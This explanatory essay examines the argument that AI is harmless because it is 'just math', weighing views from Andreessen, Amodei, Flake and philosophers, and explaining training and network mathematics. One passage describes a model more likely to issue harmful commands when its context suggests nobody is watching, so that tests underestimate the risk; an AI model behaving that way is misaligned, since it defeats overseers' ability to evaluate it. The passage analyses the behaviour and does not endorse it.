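# Calling AI "just statistics" or "matrix multiplication" as an objection to AI risk

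## What the objection says

The renaming objection is the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) is not dangerous because it is "just" statistics, math or matrix multiplication. People usually raise it in response to a warning, for example that AI systems could escape human control or help someone make a weapon. Most versions concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Halvar Flake, who blogs about reverse engineering and mathematics, gave a typical version in ADD / XOR / ROL's *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025). He was baffled that intelligent people credit human-like powers to something that, to him, "is just MatMul with interspersed nonlinearities". MatMul is short for matrix multiplication. Two years earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had called AI "math – code – computers" in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes.

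Calling AI "just statistics" or "matrix multiplication" as an objection to AI risk combines a literal claim with an inference. The literal claim is that the system runs on matrix multiplications and that engineers obtained it by fitting numbers to data. The inference, signaled by the word "just", is that such a system cannot be dangerous. A person can make the literal claim without the inference. For example, *Mathematics of LLMs* (2026), an explanation of language models for readers trained in linguistics, statistics and mathematics, deliberately avoids human-like terms in favor of names for what each component does. Its stated reason is that the usual jargon confuses newcomers.

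### The literal claim

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion of them, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch 2026). The model takes some text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model is trained on this task, which is called next-token prediction. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) writes the probability of each possible token, given all the tokens before it, as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high probability. To produce a text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

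The matrix multiplications happen inside each run. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs (x₁, x₂, …) by weights (w₁, w₂, …), adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed rule, the "nonlinearity" in Flake's phrase. One common rule turns any negative total into zero, so the output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where b is another adjustable number. Computing the weighted sums for a whole layer at once means multiplying a list of numbers by a table of numbers, or matrix. *Inside the Matrix* (2023), from the makers of the widely used programming library PyTorch, describes these multiplications as the building blocks of today's models.

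"Statistics" refers to how engineers find the weights. They give the model a stretch of real text and compare its probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. Pietsch gives the usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, as L = −Σ p(i) log q(i), where q(i) is the probability the model gave to token i, and p(i) is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other. The loss is therefore −log q for the actual next token. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. An automatic procedure, gradient descent, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

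Everyone in the dispute can accept the account so far. Pietsch accepts every step of it and still argues that the procedure identifies causal structure in text and is more than interpolation or formula fitting.

Predicting text is also only the first stage of training. This stage produces what Millière and Buckner call a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but the later stages reward it for things other than matching existing text.

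Most people use AI as a deployed system, which is a trained model together with its tools, instructions, memory and permissions. The same model can run in a chat window with no access to anything else, or in a program that reads a company's email and runs commands on its servers. "Matrix multiplication" describes the model equally well in both cases.

### Four conclusions from the same words

People who say "it's just math" go on to quite different conclusions, and often to more than one at a time.

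Flake argues that AI has no mind. He finds it as strange to ask whether an LLM might "wake up" as to ask whether a numerical weather simulation might, and he denies that ethics, fear or a will to survive can apply to a function that generates sequences of words. Whether he is right depends on what those words mean and what something must be like for them to apply, which is a question for the philosophy of mind, perhaps helped by studies of what goes on inside models. A list of accidents would not settle it. Flake does not conclude that the systems are safe. He writes that nobody can currently calculate how often a model will generate a harmful sequence, and that anything can happen when someone feeds a random sequence generator into a computer's command line.

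Others conclude that AI lacks some capability. TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023) argues that better programming may bring better matrix multiplication but does not lead directly to better intelligence, any more than extra electrical power would. Evidence for this kind of claim has to come from how systems perform on tasks, but Millière and Buckner point out that a model may pass a test because the questions were in its training data, or fail one for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A claim that AI lacks a capability may also stop being true when newer models are released.

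A third group concludes that AI is not dangerous, or not in the way others warn. In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Neil Chilson reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would exterminate humanity. Chilson answers that language models are "prediction without steering". He argues that steering the world takes feedback, memory, a means of acting and lasting goals, and that a text predictor has no goals and cannot act. He acknowledges that companies use language models to build agents, programs that pursue tasks over many steps, but says engineers use traditional, interpretable methods to write the parts that plan and set goals. Whether that is true depends on the product, since engineers can also leave the planning to the model. Checking it requires evidence about how deployed systems work,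 what access they have and what they have done with it.

The objection is also used to argue against regulating AI, or at least against special laws for it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told a technology conference that AI is ordinary complex software, not an alien mind, and that safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one. He expected market forces to make companies check their products before release, according to 24 Канал's *Уся галузь ШІ виступає за регулювання й сповільнення*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on TechCrunch. Governments regulate many ordinary things, so even if AI is ordinary software, it may still need regulation. Judging whether it does requires knowing how well markets, lawsuits and existing law prevent harm, especially to people who never bought the product.

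Some writers accept one of these conclusions but reject a related one. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the idea that machines will form their own goals and turn on humanity, but accepts that AI can be dangerous and calls for government-mandated standards. Even Chilson ends by calling for governance of cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption. Other writers combine the conclusions. The subheading of Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator* (2025) says that people will worry less once they understand why text generators "cannot think", which moves from a claim about minds to a claim about danger in one sentence.

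### What "dangerous" covers

Much of the confusion comes from the word "dangerous", because "AI risk" covers at least three kinds of harm. The first is misuse, where a person uses AI to cause harm deliberately. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* is sceptical of extinction but takes misuse seriously. It cites disclosures by the AI company Anthropic that China had used its AI to surveil the Uyghur minority and that military researchers had tried to use it to create biological weapons. The second is accidents, where error or unreliability causes harm nobody intended. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that AI needs no ambitions of its own to do major harm, and that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can be enough. The third is harm from systems that pursue aims nobody intended. The scenario of Yudkowsky and Soares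 is an extreme example. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised a more immediate concern in TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, that agents might drain bank accounts or impersonate people without their consent.

Researchers also distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do when someone makes it try, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to act. A model might be able to write working malicious code on request but never do so unasked. Another might often attempt things beyond its instructions but lack the capability to finish them.

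Even if it succeeded, the objection "It has no goals, it's just statistics" would answer only warnings about harm from unintended aims. That harm depends on a propensity in the system itself, as well as on its capability. Misuse also requires a capable system, but the intention comes from a person. Accidents may require only poor reliability and wide permissions, so if a model is weaker than it looks, accidents could be more likely where its owners trust it too much.

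### Two replies about names

The most common reply to the objection is that a name does not change what a system can do. Scott Alexander makes this reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of description, which are different true accounts of one system, such as its hardware, its algorithm or its task. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, and on a leading theory the brain learns by predicting its next sensations, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about any of these. Alexander argues that people likewise cannot tell from a model's training task what the trained model does inside. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from the training task that a model lacks an ability.

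A broader version of the objection came up in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a link to Flake's post *A non anthropomorphized view of LLMs*. One commenter objected that functions between large vector spaces "can do an awful lot", and that physics would describe a brain as such a function too. The reply was that Flake had never claimed LLMs fall far short of human intelligence, and that experts dispute whether purely linear maps can describe a brain or the universe.

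The reply applies equally to names that make a system sound grander. President Trump recently ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, as printed in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, defines the new term as US law already defined the old one, and the renaming did not change what any system could do.

Another reply is that people on both sides choose names to persuade. Deflationary names such as "autocomplete" make a system sound simpler or weaker, and inflationary ones make it sound more capable or more like a mind. Each side accuses the other of doing this. Chilson charges Yudkowsky and Soares with a "linguistic sleight of hand" for building the power to act into their definition of intelligence, and the forum commenter brought almost the same charge against those who infer weakness from "just a mathematical function".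 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told TIME that people should think of AI as a new species. Huang calls the extinction warnings "doomsday narratives" in Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. GZERO Media points to a financial motive, remarking that AI companies preparing to sell shares gain from presenting their models as all-powerful. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes on the new federal term, considers such labels "just marketing". A speaker's motive is a reason to check a description, but a description chosen to persuade can still be accurate.

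### Which evidence bears on what

Both sides accept the literal claim that these systems multiply matrices, and the systems' general design is public, so no new research is needed to establish it. Whether it follows that they cannot be dangerous is partly a question of logic, which one can consider before looking at any particular machine.

Millière and Buckner sort evidence about capability by whether it concerns models before or after training. The architecture, training task and data are known before training, and mathematicians can use the architecture to prove that a given type of network cannot solve certain problems, at least without changes to its design or the way it runs. Researchers can detect most other abilities only in the trained model, by running controlled tests of its behaviour and by altering its internal workings and recording what changes. Assessing propensity and actual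 harm requires observing deployed systems with their tools and permissions in place.

Researchers can test how names for AI influence people by giving listeners different descriptions of the same system and comparing their judgements. The public record also shows who uses which description and for what purpose. Regulators draw on all of this evidence, but experiments can't settle how much risk to accept or who should bear it, so regulators must also decide that.

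## Whether the conclusion follows from the name

### Andreessen's argument

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape, runs a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error is giving something a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as a colour to the number seven. He argues that people and animals have motives because billions of years of evolution prepared them to fight for survival, whereas AI has no such history and is "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. He says it has no goals "because it's not alive", and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

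Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI is math, code and computers, so it is not alive.
2. Nothing that is not alive has goals.
3. So AI has no goals.
4. Something without goals will not try to kill anyone.
5. So AI will not try to kill anyone.

Andreessen's argument needs line 2, that nothing lifeless has goals, but he never states it. His remark about evolution explains how animals came to have goals, but it doesn't show that only evolution could produce them. Training might too, since engineers reward some models for reaching a particular result.

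Whether the missing premise is true also depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is a felt desire, the premise is plausible, but then the argument shows only that AI will not feel a wish to kill. A heat-seeking missile feels no such wish either, but it still follows an aircraft that turns. "Goal" can also mean a tendency to steer towards one outcome by different routes as circumstances change. The missile and a chess program both have goals in that sense, and neither is alive, so the premise is false. Finding out whether an AI system has such goals requires watching what it does when circumstances change.

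Like other objections that AI has no goals, the argument does not rule out harm from misuse or accidents, and Andreessen's essay treats people using AI to do bad things as a separate risk. The shorter version, "it's just math, so it isn't dangerous," works only if nothing without goals is dangerous, but floods and faulty brakes have no goals and are dangerous.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who posted an annotated copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen does not keep to his description of AI as math and code. A few pages earlier, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. Andreessen could reply that "compassionate" describes how the tutor's words come across and implies no feeling, but someone who calls a system hostile or deceptive can likewise be describing how its words come across, without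 implying feeling.

In March 2024 Andreessen used the name to argue against regulation, writing on Twitter that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". He had told a podcast that he wrote his 2023 essay because demands for new laws had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. The 2024 claim is literally true, because any rule about AI stops somebody from running some computation. But it implies that governments should not restrict AI only if it is wrong to restrict any use of math, which few people believe. Laws against computer fraud forbid running certain code on other people's machines, and laws against poisoning restrict chemistry in the same loose sense. It is still reasonable to worry that a badly written rule could cover ordinary software or chips.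 Whether a particular rule does so depends on how it defines AI.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered Andreessen at a conference in San Francisco in November 2024 by asking, "Isn't your brain just math?" He said that a neuron fires and sums up calculations, and that by the same logic nobody should have been afraid of Hitler (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*).

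This is a reductio ad absurdum, which disproves a claim by deriving something plainly false from it. A brain is just math in the same sense as an AI model, because its cells add up signals and pass on a result. If everything that is just math were harmless, no one with a brain would be dangerous. But Hitler was dangerous, so being just math doesn't make something harmless.

The reductio proves that "harmless" does not follow from "just math", but it does not prove that AI is dangerous. A pocket calculator is also just math, and it threatens nobody. Because the description fits both the calculator and Hitler's brain, it cannot help anyone tell which to worry about. Amodei did not claim to have shown more. At the same conference, he said that the models of late 2024 were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk, and that he was concerned about the agents then starting to appear.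 He based this judgement on what the systems could do.

One reply to the reductio is that mathematics only describes a brain, whereas an AI model is a mathematical function. Flake's comparison of a language model to a weather simulation draws on the intuition that a computer can simulate a storm without anyone getting wet. But a function in the abstract does nothing, and people worry about a program running on physical chips. Whether a computed version of something counts as the real thing depends on what it is. Unlike computed rain, a computed chess move is real, and a computed payment order moves real money if the bank's system accepts it. So the distinction may matter for pain or cruelty, but it doesn't rule out harms caused through text and commands.

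When Flake called models "just MatMul", somebody gave a version of Amodei's reply, that a brain is just proteins and currents. ADD / XOR / ROL grants that this was a correct criticism of such a simple argument, then offers a longer one about how people and models differ.

### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner call the general form of this mistake the redescription fallacy, which is arguing that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity simply because one can explain its operations in less abstract, more deflationary terms. They point out that it would be silly to say a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings, since the hammers and strings are how it produces harmony. The same goes for a brain and its firing neurons. They argue that what matters is whether simple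 operations, organized in the right way, can carry out the process in question.

They also say the argument becomes valid if somebody adds evidence that this kind of system is inherently incapable of the thing in question. The fallacy is therefore leaving out that evidence, and calling a model "linear algebra" is not a mistake in itself.

Millière and Buckner (2024) also note, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, that one could in principle write out an entire language model as a single enormous function, but that this would not explain why it behaved as it did in a particular case. To explain that, researchers have to identify the parts responsible, for instance by changing one part, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the output changes. Nearly every part of the model multiplies matrices during every answer, so calling the model "matrix multiplication" does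 not identify what caused a particular answer. It also does not distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, which performs the same multiplications with random weights and predicts no better than chance.

The philosopher Colin Klein thinks this argument also undermines itself. In *What Do Language Models Model?* (2025), Klein points out that no computer "really" does linear algebra, since at a lower level there are only logic gates, the tiny switches that make up chips. Someone who says that a model is "really" just multiplying matrices has picked a convenient level of description. If a lower-level description always ruled out the higher-level one, the logic gates would rule out the matrices, and the physics of electrons would rule out the gates. Klein concludes that a critic needs more support than the redescription provides, and arguably needs more of it the more deflationary the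 conclusion is.

This weak inference may persuade people because "AI is just math" resembles what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called a "deepity". A deepity is a sentence with two readings, one true but trivial, the other false but astonishing if it were true. One of his examples was "Love is just a word", which is true of the word "love" but not of love itself. Read literally, "AI is just math" means that computers compute. It can also mean that AI can do no more than people expect of sums on paper, which would be very reassuring if someone could show it. A listener who agrees with the literal reading may feel that they have agreed to the reassuring one.

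### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it performs. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. An old cash register and a new one both add up prices, but one uses gears and the other a chip, and they may represent the numbers differently. Knowing that a machine adds is therefore not enough to work out its method. Clocks also have gears, so finding gears in a machine does not show that it adds.

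Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* applies the scheme to language models. At the computational level, their training task is to predict the next token. At the implementation level, parallel hardware performs huge numbers of matrix multiplications. The level between them, which covers the representations and procedures a model has learned, remains poorly understood. Phrases such as "pattern matching" are therefore true, but at the wrong level to explain what a model has learned. Kelly compares them to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is accurate but does not explain why the river carved this valley and not another. Studies of the insides of trained models have begun to explain the middle level, but only in parts.

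Kelly thinks the plain description has some use. Knowing the training task helps predict some failures, such as a preference for likely continuations over accurate ones and poorer results on rare kinds of problem. He also criticizes accounts that treat models as close to human thinkers, because such accounts don't easily explain why a model solves a reasoning problem in one wording and fails it in another.

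Safety questions arise at all these levels. The hardware determines how much electricity a system needs and whether cutting the power would stop it. The training task suggests what kinds of error to expect. Whether a model can plan a break-in to a computer network depends on what it learned, which the terms "matrix multiplication" and "statistics" do not describe.

### The training task and the trained model

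Scott Alexander's argument from 2026 applies the same thought to "it's just a next-token predictor". His essay in Astral Codex Ten lines up people and language models level by level:

| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the design | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | AI companies, which seek profit |
| How it learns | By predicting the next sensation | By predicting the next token |
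| What it learns | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a model of the world too, and methods of its own |
| What carries this out | Neurons | Weights |

In Alexander's view, people who call AI a mere predictor describe the machine by how it learned and the person by what the person learned. The two look more alike when both are described in the same way. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but later the child just adds. Alexander argues that a model likewise need not answer a math question by recalling which word fragments tend to appear near one another.

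In his example of a monk, evolution shaped the monk's brain for reproduction, yet the monk uses that brain to take a vow of celibacy. If selection can produce something that acts against what it selected for, then the fact that a model "was only trained to predict text" does not show that the finished model will only predict text. It also does not show that the model will have ambitions.

One objection is that brains and models differ in ways that may matter. Flake lists several differences in ADD / XOR / ROL. Hundreds of millions of years of harsh selection shaped the human brain, which also takes in far more information at once, works under a complicated mix of hormones and constantly monitors the body's energy. Alexander himself calls his comparison of sensations with tokens close but not exact. A child acts on the world and feels what happens, while a base model learns from what other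 people wrote. If fear and the will to survive come from having a body that can die, a text predictor might lack them however well it reasons. Millière and Buckner, who reject the redescription fallacy, also see major differences between evolved nervous systems and engineered networks.

Alexander concedes that the algorithms will differ and that some of the differences might be important. His comparison shows that a model's training task is not enough to establish that it lacks an ability, but it does not show that models think as people do. The one detailed study he cites of a model's internal workings cannot establish such a broad likeness. Flake's list of differences has a similar weakness. Each difference could explain why a model lacks some human trait, but someone still has to show that the model lacks the trait and that the danger depends on it. Flake also says he can calculate the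 probability that a model will produce a given sentence but cannot begin to do so for a person. This is a real difference in what people know about the two, but it does not make the model weaker.

### Arguments about minds

Philosophers have examined "just matrix multiplication" most closely as an argument against machine minds. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues study two ways of debunking the idea that language models have mental states. Two of the four authors work at Google, which sells such models.

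The "robustness strategy" starts from a model's failures. If a student does well on their own tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that the student memorized the answers. Similarly, if a model passes a test and then fails a slightly altered version, observers should become less confident that it has the tested ability.

This kind of evidence can be informative, but a failure may have another cause. For example, models have trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. People also fail in predictable ways. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah, and nobody concludes that they cannot understand questions. It is also hard to say how much a test question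 must differ from the training data to count as new.

Critics using the etiological strategy argue instead that the causes of a model's output, either how engineers trained it or how it computes, leave no room for a mind. "Just matrix multiplication" is an objection of this kind. In one version, the mental explanation is unnecessary because the mechanical one already covers everything. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the mechanical one is better. The two don't obviously compete. A neuroscientist's account of why someone reached for a glass does not normally refute the explanation that the person was thirsty. The mechanical account also isn't clearly better, because it would fit any output and so predicts none in particular. The mental explanation that a model can keep track of what other people believe predicts success on new tests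 of that skill, so it can turn out to be wrong.

Their complaint that these explanations predict nothing applies more to matrix multiplication than to next-token prediction. Kelly's examples show that knowing the training task lets us make some predictions, at least about where models go wrong.

Another version of the strategy uses the mechanism to rule out a mental state. One might argue that a model cannot feel pain because multiplying matrices involves no body, and only something with a body can feel pain. This argument has the extra premise that Andreessen's lacks, but scientists disagree about whether consciousness needs a body, so the premise is uncertain.

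Grzankowski and colleagues do find one debunking argument plausible. When a model reports having experiences, its training is a good alternative explanation, because the training text is full of people reporting theirs and a model would learn to produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Unlike "it's matrix multiplication", this argument identifies a specific source for a specific behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it can be legitimate to ascribe beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, but they advise much more caution about consciousness and do not claim to have settled the matter.

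Settling whether an AI has a mind would not show whether it is dangerous. A virus can kill millions of people without having a mind, and newborn babies threaten nobody even though they have one. Desires in the undemanding sense have some bearing on danger. On that account, a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and plays the usual part in bringing about action, so a system with desires would tend to do some things and not others. Whether it also feels anything matters much less for what it might do to people, though it matters a great deal for how people should treat it.

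### Risk without mental words

If talk of goals and wants is a category error, we should be able to drop it and see what worry remains. Flake does this in ADD / XOR / ROL. He pictures each word or token as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a text as a path from point to point. Each token the model produces extends the path. Some paths have bad results when a person reads them or another computer acts on them. For Flake, safety means being able to calculate and limit the probability of those paths.

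The calculation is easy for any one text. If x is the prompt and the output y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

The model supplies every factor on the right. Let U be the set of all outputs that people do not want. The probability of getting one of them is the sum over the whole set:

P(U | x) = Σ P(y | x), for all y in U.

A safety guarantee would state that this sum stays below some small number for every prompt the system is likely to receive. If the sum were one in a million and the system ran 100 million times a day, it would produce about 100 unwanted outputs a day.

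Nobody can currently calculate that sum. Flake's main reason is that people can define U only by giving examples. There is no formula for "text that helps someone build a weapon". There are also far too many possible texts to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Testers can draw a sample, but it may miss rare events. If 10,000 test runs produce nothing bad, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At 100 million runs a day, that would be up to 30,000 unwanted outputs daily, and this figure assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will use. Flake adds that for any unwanted text short enough to fit, somebody can look for the prompt that makes it most likely. A low average rate among ordinary users therefore offers little protection against an attacker.

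Tools complicate the calculation further. A command that deletes files is just a line of text in a chat window, but it is a serious problem when a program passes it to a server, so U depends on the permissions a system has. When an agent reads a web page or gets an answer from another program, that material also becomes part of the path. The calculation then requires the probability of each outside response as well as the model's own probabilities.

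Flake thinks human terms confuse the issue. He compares calling an AI agent a possible "insider threat" to suspecting dice of a conspiracy. But unlike a die's, a model's probabilities depend on everything in its context, which can include signs of whether it is being watched. If harmful commands were more likely after text suggesting that nobody monitors the system, tests that the context identifies as tests would give too low a rate of such commands. That describes much of what people fear when they say that a model might hide its intentions, and it does so without mentioning a mind. The human phrase sums up a pattern that would otherwise need a long list of contexts, but it also suggests things nobody has observed, such as resentment. In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke agrees with Flake's description of models and of brains and still defends human terms, so agreement on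 the mathematics does not settle which vocabulary to use.

The restatement also partly answers Andreessen, who asks in his essay what testable hypothesis those who warn of extinction have and what would falsify it. For an existing system, researchers can specify its permissions, the kinds of prompt it receives and which outputs count as harmful, then estimate how often harmful outputs occur. That estimate could show that a prediction of a high rate was wrong. Researchers can't measure systems that nobody has built, so his complaint is still partly valid for those.

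### When the description comes with a limit

Millière and Buckner's condition for a valid argument shows how to rebuild the renaming objection so that its conclusion follows. The description has to come with a limit, and the limit has to matter for the harm in question:

1. This AI system is of a certain kind.
2. No system of that kind can do X.
3. A certain harm requires the ability to do X.
4. Nothing else in the deployed system supplies X.
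5. So this system cannot cause that harm.

The piano also illustrates this version. A pianist can play harmonies but cannot make a single held note swell, because the sound can only fade once the hammer has left the string. "It's only hammers and strings" is therefore a good reason to expect no swelling notes. Mathematicians have proved limits of this sort for some kinds of network under particular assumptions.

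Klein attempts an argument of this kind about language. He distinguishes linear formats, such as lists, whose items stand in a single order, from richer formats, such as branching diagrams, where one item can connect to several others. He argues that human language relies on the richer kind, and that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, supports at best the linear kind. He concludes that models reproduce patterns in text by means very different from ours. Klein limits the argument to very simple language models and says he is not entirely happy with the draft, though he stands by its general line. Unlike "just linear algebra", his argument rests on a specific property of the design and includes a stated consequence.

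Even if Klein is right, his conclusion does not imply that AI is harmless. He holds that models have learned to use language in their own way, and he does not consider this especially deflationary. A fraudulent email can deceive its victim regardless of the format of the computation that produced it. Anyone who cites the limit he describes as a reason not to worry would have to name a harm that requires the richer format.

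The premise about the rest of the system is easy to overlook. A model that cannot reliably multiply long numbers can still send them to a calculator program, so a proof about the model alone may not apply to the model with tools, memory and repeated attempts. The claim that no system of a given kind can do X is also weaker when it rests on existing models' failures instead of a proof, since newer models may succeed.

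By this standard Flake does not make the strong version of the objection, because he states no limit on what language models can do. He expects the number of problems they can solve to keep growing, and thinks their effect on the world might be comparable to electrification's.

### Sceptics who attack a premise about risk

A person can doubt that AI will destroy humanity without appealing to what AI is made of. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, did so in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). The case she examined holds that people will build superhuman AI with goals, that those goals will probably be bad for humanity, and that such AI would be powerful enough to achieve them. Grace looked for gaps at each step. Useful AI might pursue goals weakly, without pushing one outcome to its extreme. It might learn human values closely enough to avoid catastrophe. Great intelligence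 might not bring overwhelming power, since much of humans' power comes from cooperation and accumulated knowledge. She also pointed out that similar reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which have their own goals and can do more than any individual, yet have not wiped out humanity.

Blake Richards and his co-authors disputed a different step in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023. They argued that an AI would depend on people to supply its electricity and chips and to maintain its machines, so exterminating humanity would be self-destructive. The argument barely applies to smaller disasters, and it weakens if machines take over more of that work. But it gives critics something specific to dispute, such as how long a power grid could run without people.

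## What mathematics says such systems can compute

### Matrix multiplication alone

A system that only multiplied by fixed matrices would be very weak. Suppose one layer turns two inputs into a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer computes 2a + b. Substituting gives 3x₁ + x₂, which a single layer could have computed directly. The same thing happens with any number of layers. If A and B are the matrices of two successive layers, then B(Ax) = (BA)x, and BA is a single matrix. Adding a constant at each layer only adds a constant to the final result.

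A single layer cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs 1 when the total is positive. The totals for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) must both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. The totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must not be positive, but their sum is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b. No values of w₁, w₂ and b can meet both conditions. According to the university lecture notes *The XOR Problem*, this result helped trigger a slump in neural network research that lasted from about 1969 to 1986.

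A network with a nonlinear step in the middle can compute XOR. This example comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of a textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without the max steps, h₂ would be −1 for the input (0, 0), and y would be 2 instead of 0. The other three outputs would not change. The network computes XOR only because max turns that −1 into 0. The phrase "matrix multiplication" leaves out this step, but Flake's version includes the nonlinearities, so it is accurate as a list of operations.

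### Same operations, different abilities

Even an accurate list of a network's operations does not determine what it can do, because the same operations can compute different functions with different weights. In the small network, changing only the weights in the last line changes the function it computes. With y = h₁ − h₂, the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the network computes "or". With y = h₂, they are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is "and". With arbitrary weights, such as y = 0.3h₁ + 0.8h₂, they are 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.4, which is useless for any of these tasks.

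The same is true of a language model before and after training. Training starts from random weights. GPT-2, an early language model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Pietsch. A model that spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8 per token, and an untrained model does about as badly. After training, the same program carries out the same operations in the same order, but it may now translate French or write working code. "Matrix multiplication with nonlinearities" describes both models, so nobody can tell from that description whether a model has those abilities.

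Amodei's comparison with the brain made a similar point, but critics could reply that brains and programs are different kinds of thing. That reply doesn't work here, because the trained and untrained models differ only in the values of their weights. Anyone who infers weakness from the operations alone (the redescription fallacy) would have to say that the trained model is as weak as the untrained one.

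Even if this argument is correct, the operations may make some tasks impossible with any weights, as XOR is for a single layer.

### Universal approximation

A network can do far more than a single layer if it has a hidden layer, which is a nonlinear layer between the input and the output. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks of the form

G(x) = Σ αⱼ σ(yⱼ·x + θⱼ), for j = 1 to N.

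Each of the N terms is one hidden unit. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant θⱼ and applies σ, a continuous function that approaches 0 for very negative totals and 1 for very large ones. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f of inputs between 0 and 1, and any margin of error ε > 0, some network of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input. He mentions that Kurt Hornik and colleagues had obtained a similar result.

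The XOR example gives some intuition for why this works. Its units use max instead of σ, but h₁ − h₂ has a shape similar to σ's. As x₁ + x₂ increases, the difference stays at 0, then climbs to 1 and remains there. Larger weights make the climb steeper, until it is almost a step. A step up followed by a step down makes a block, and enough narrow blocks of different heights can approximate any continuous curve, like the bars of a chart.

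Cybenko set no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. His proof is by contradiction, so it does not construct the network. He wrote that he had "focused only on existence", and strongly suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". If each of 100 inputs were divided into ten ranges, using one block for every combination of ranges would take 10¹⁰⁰ blocks.

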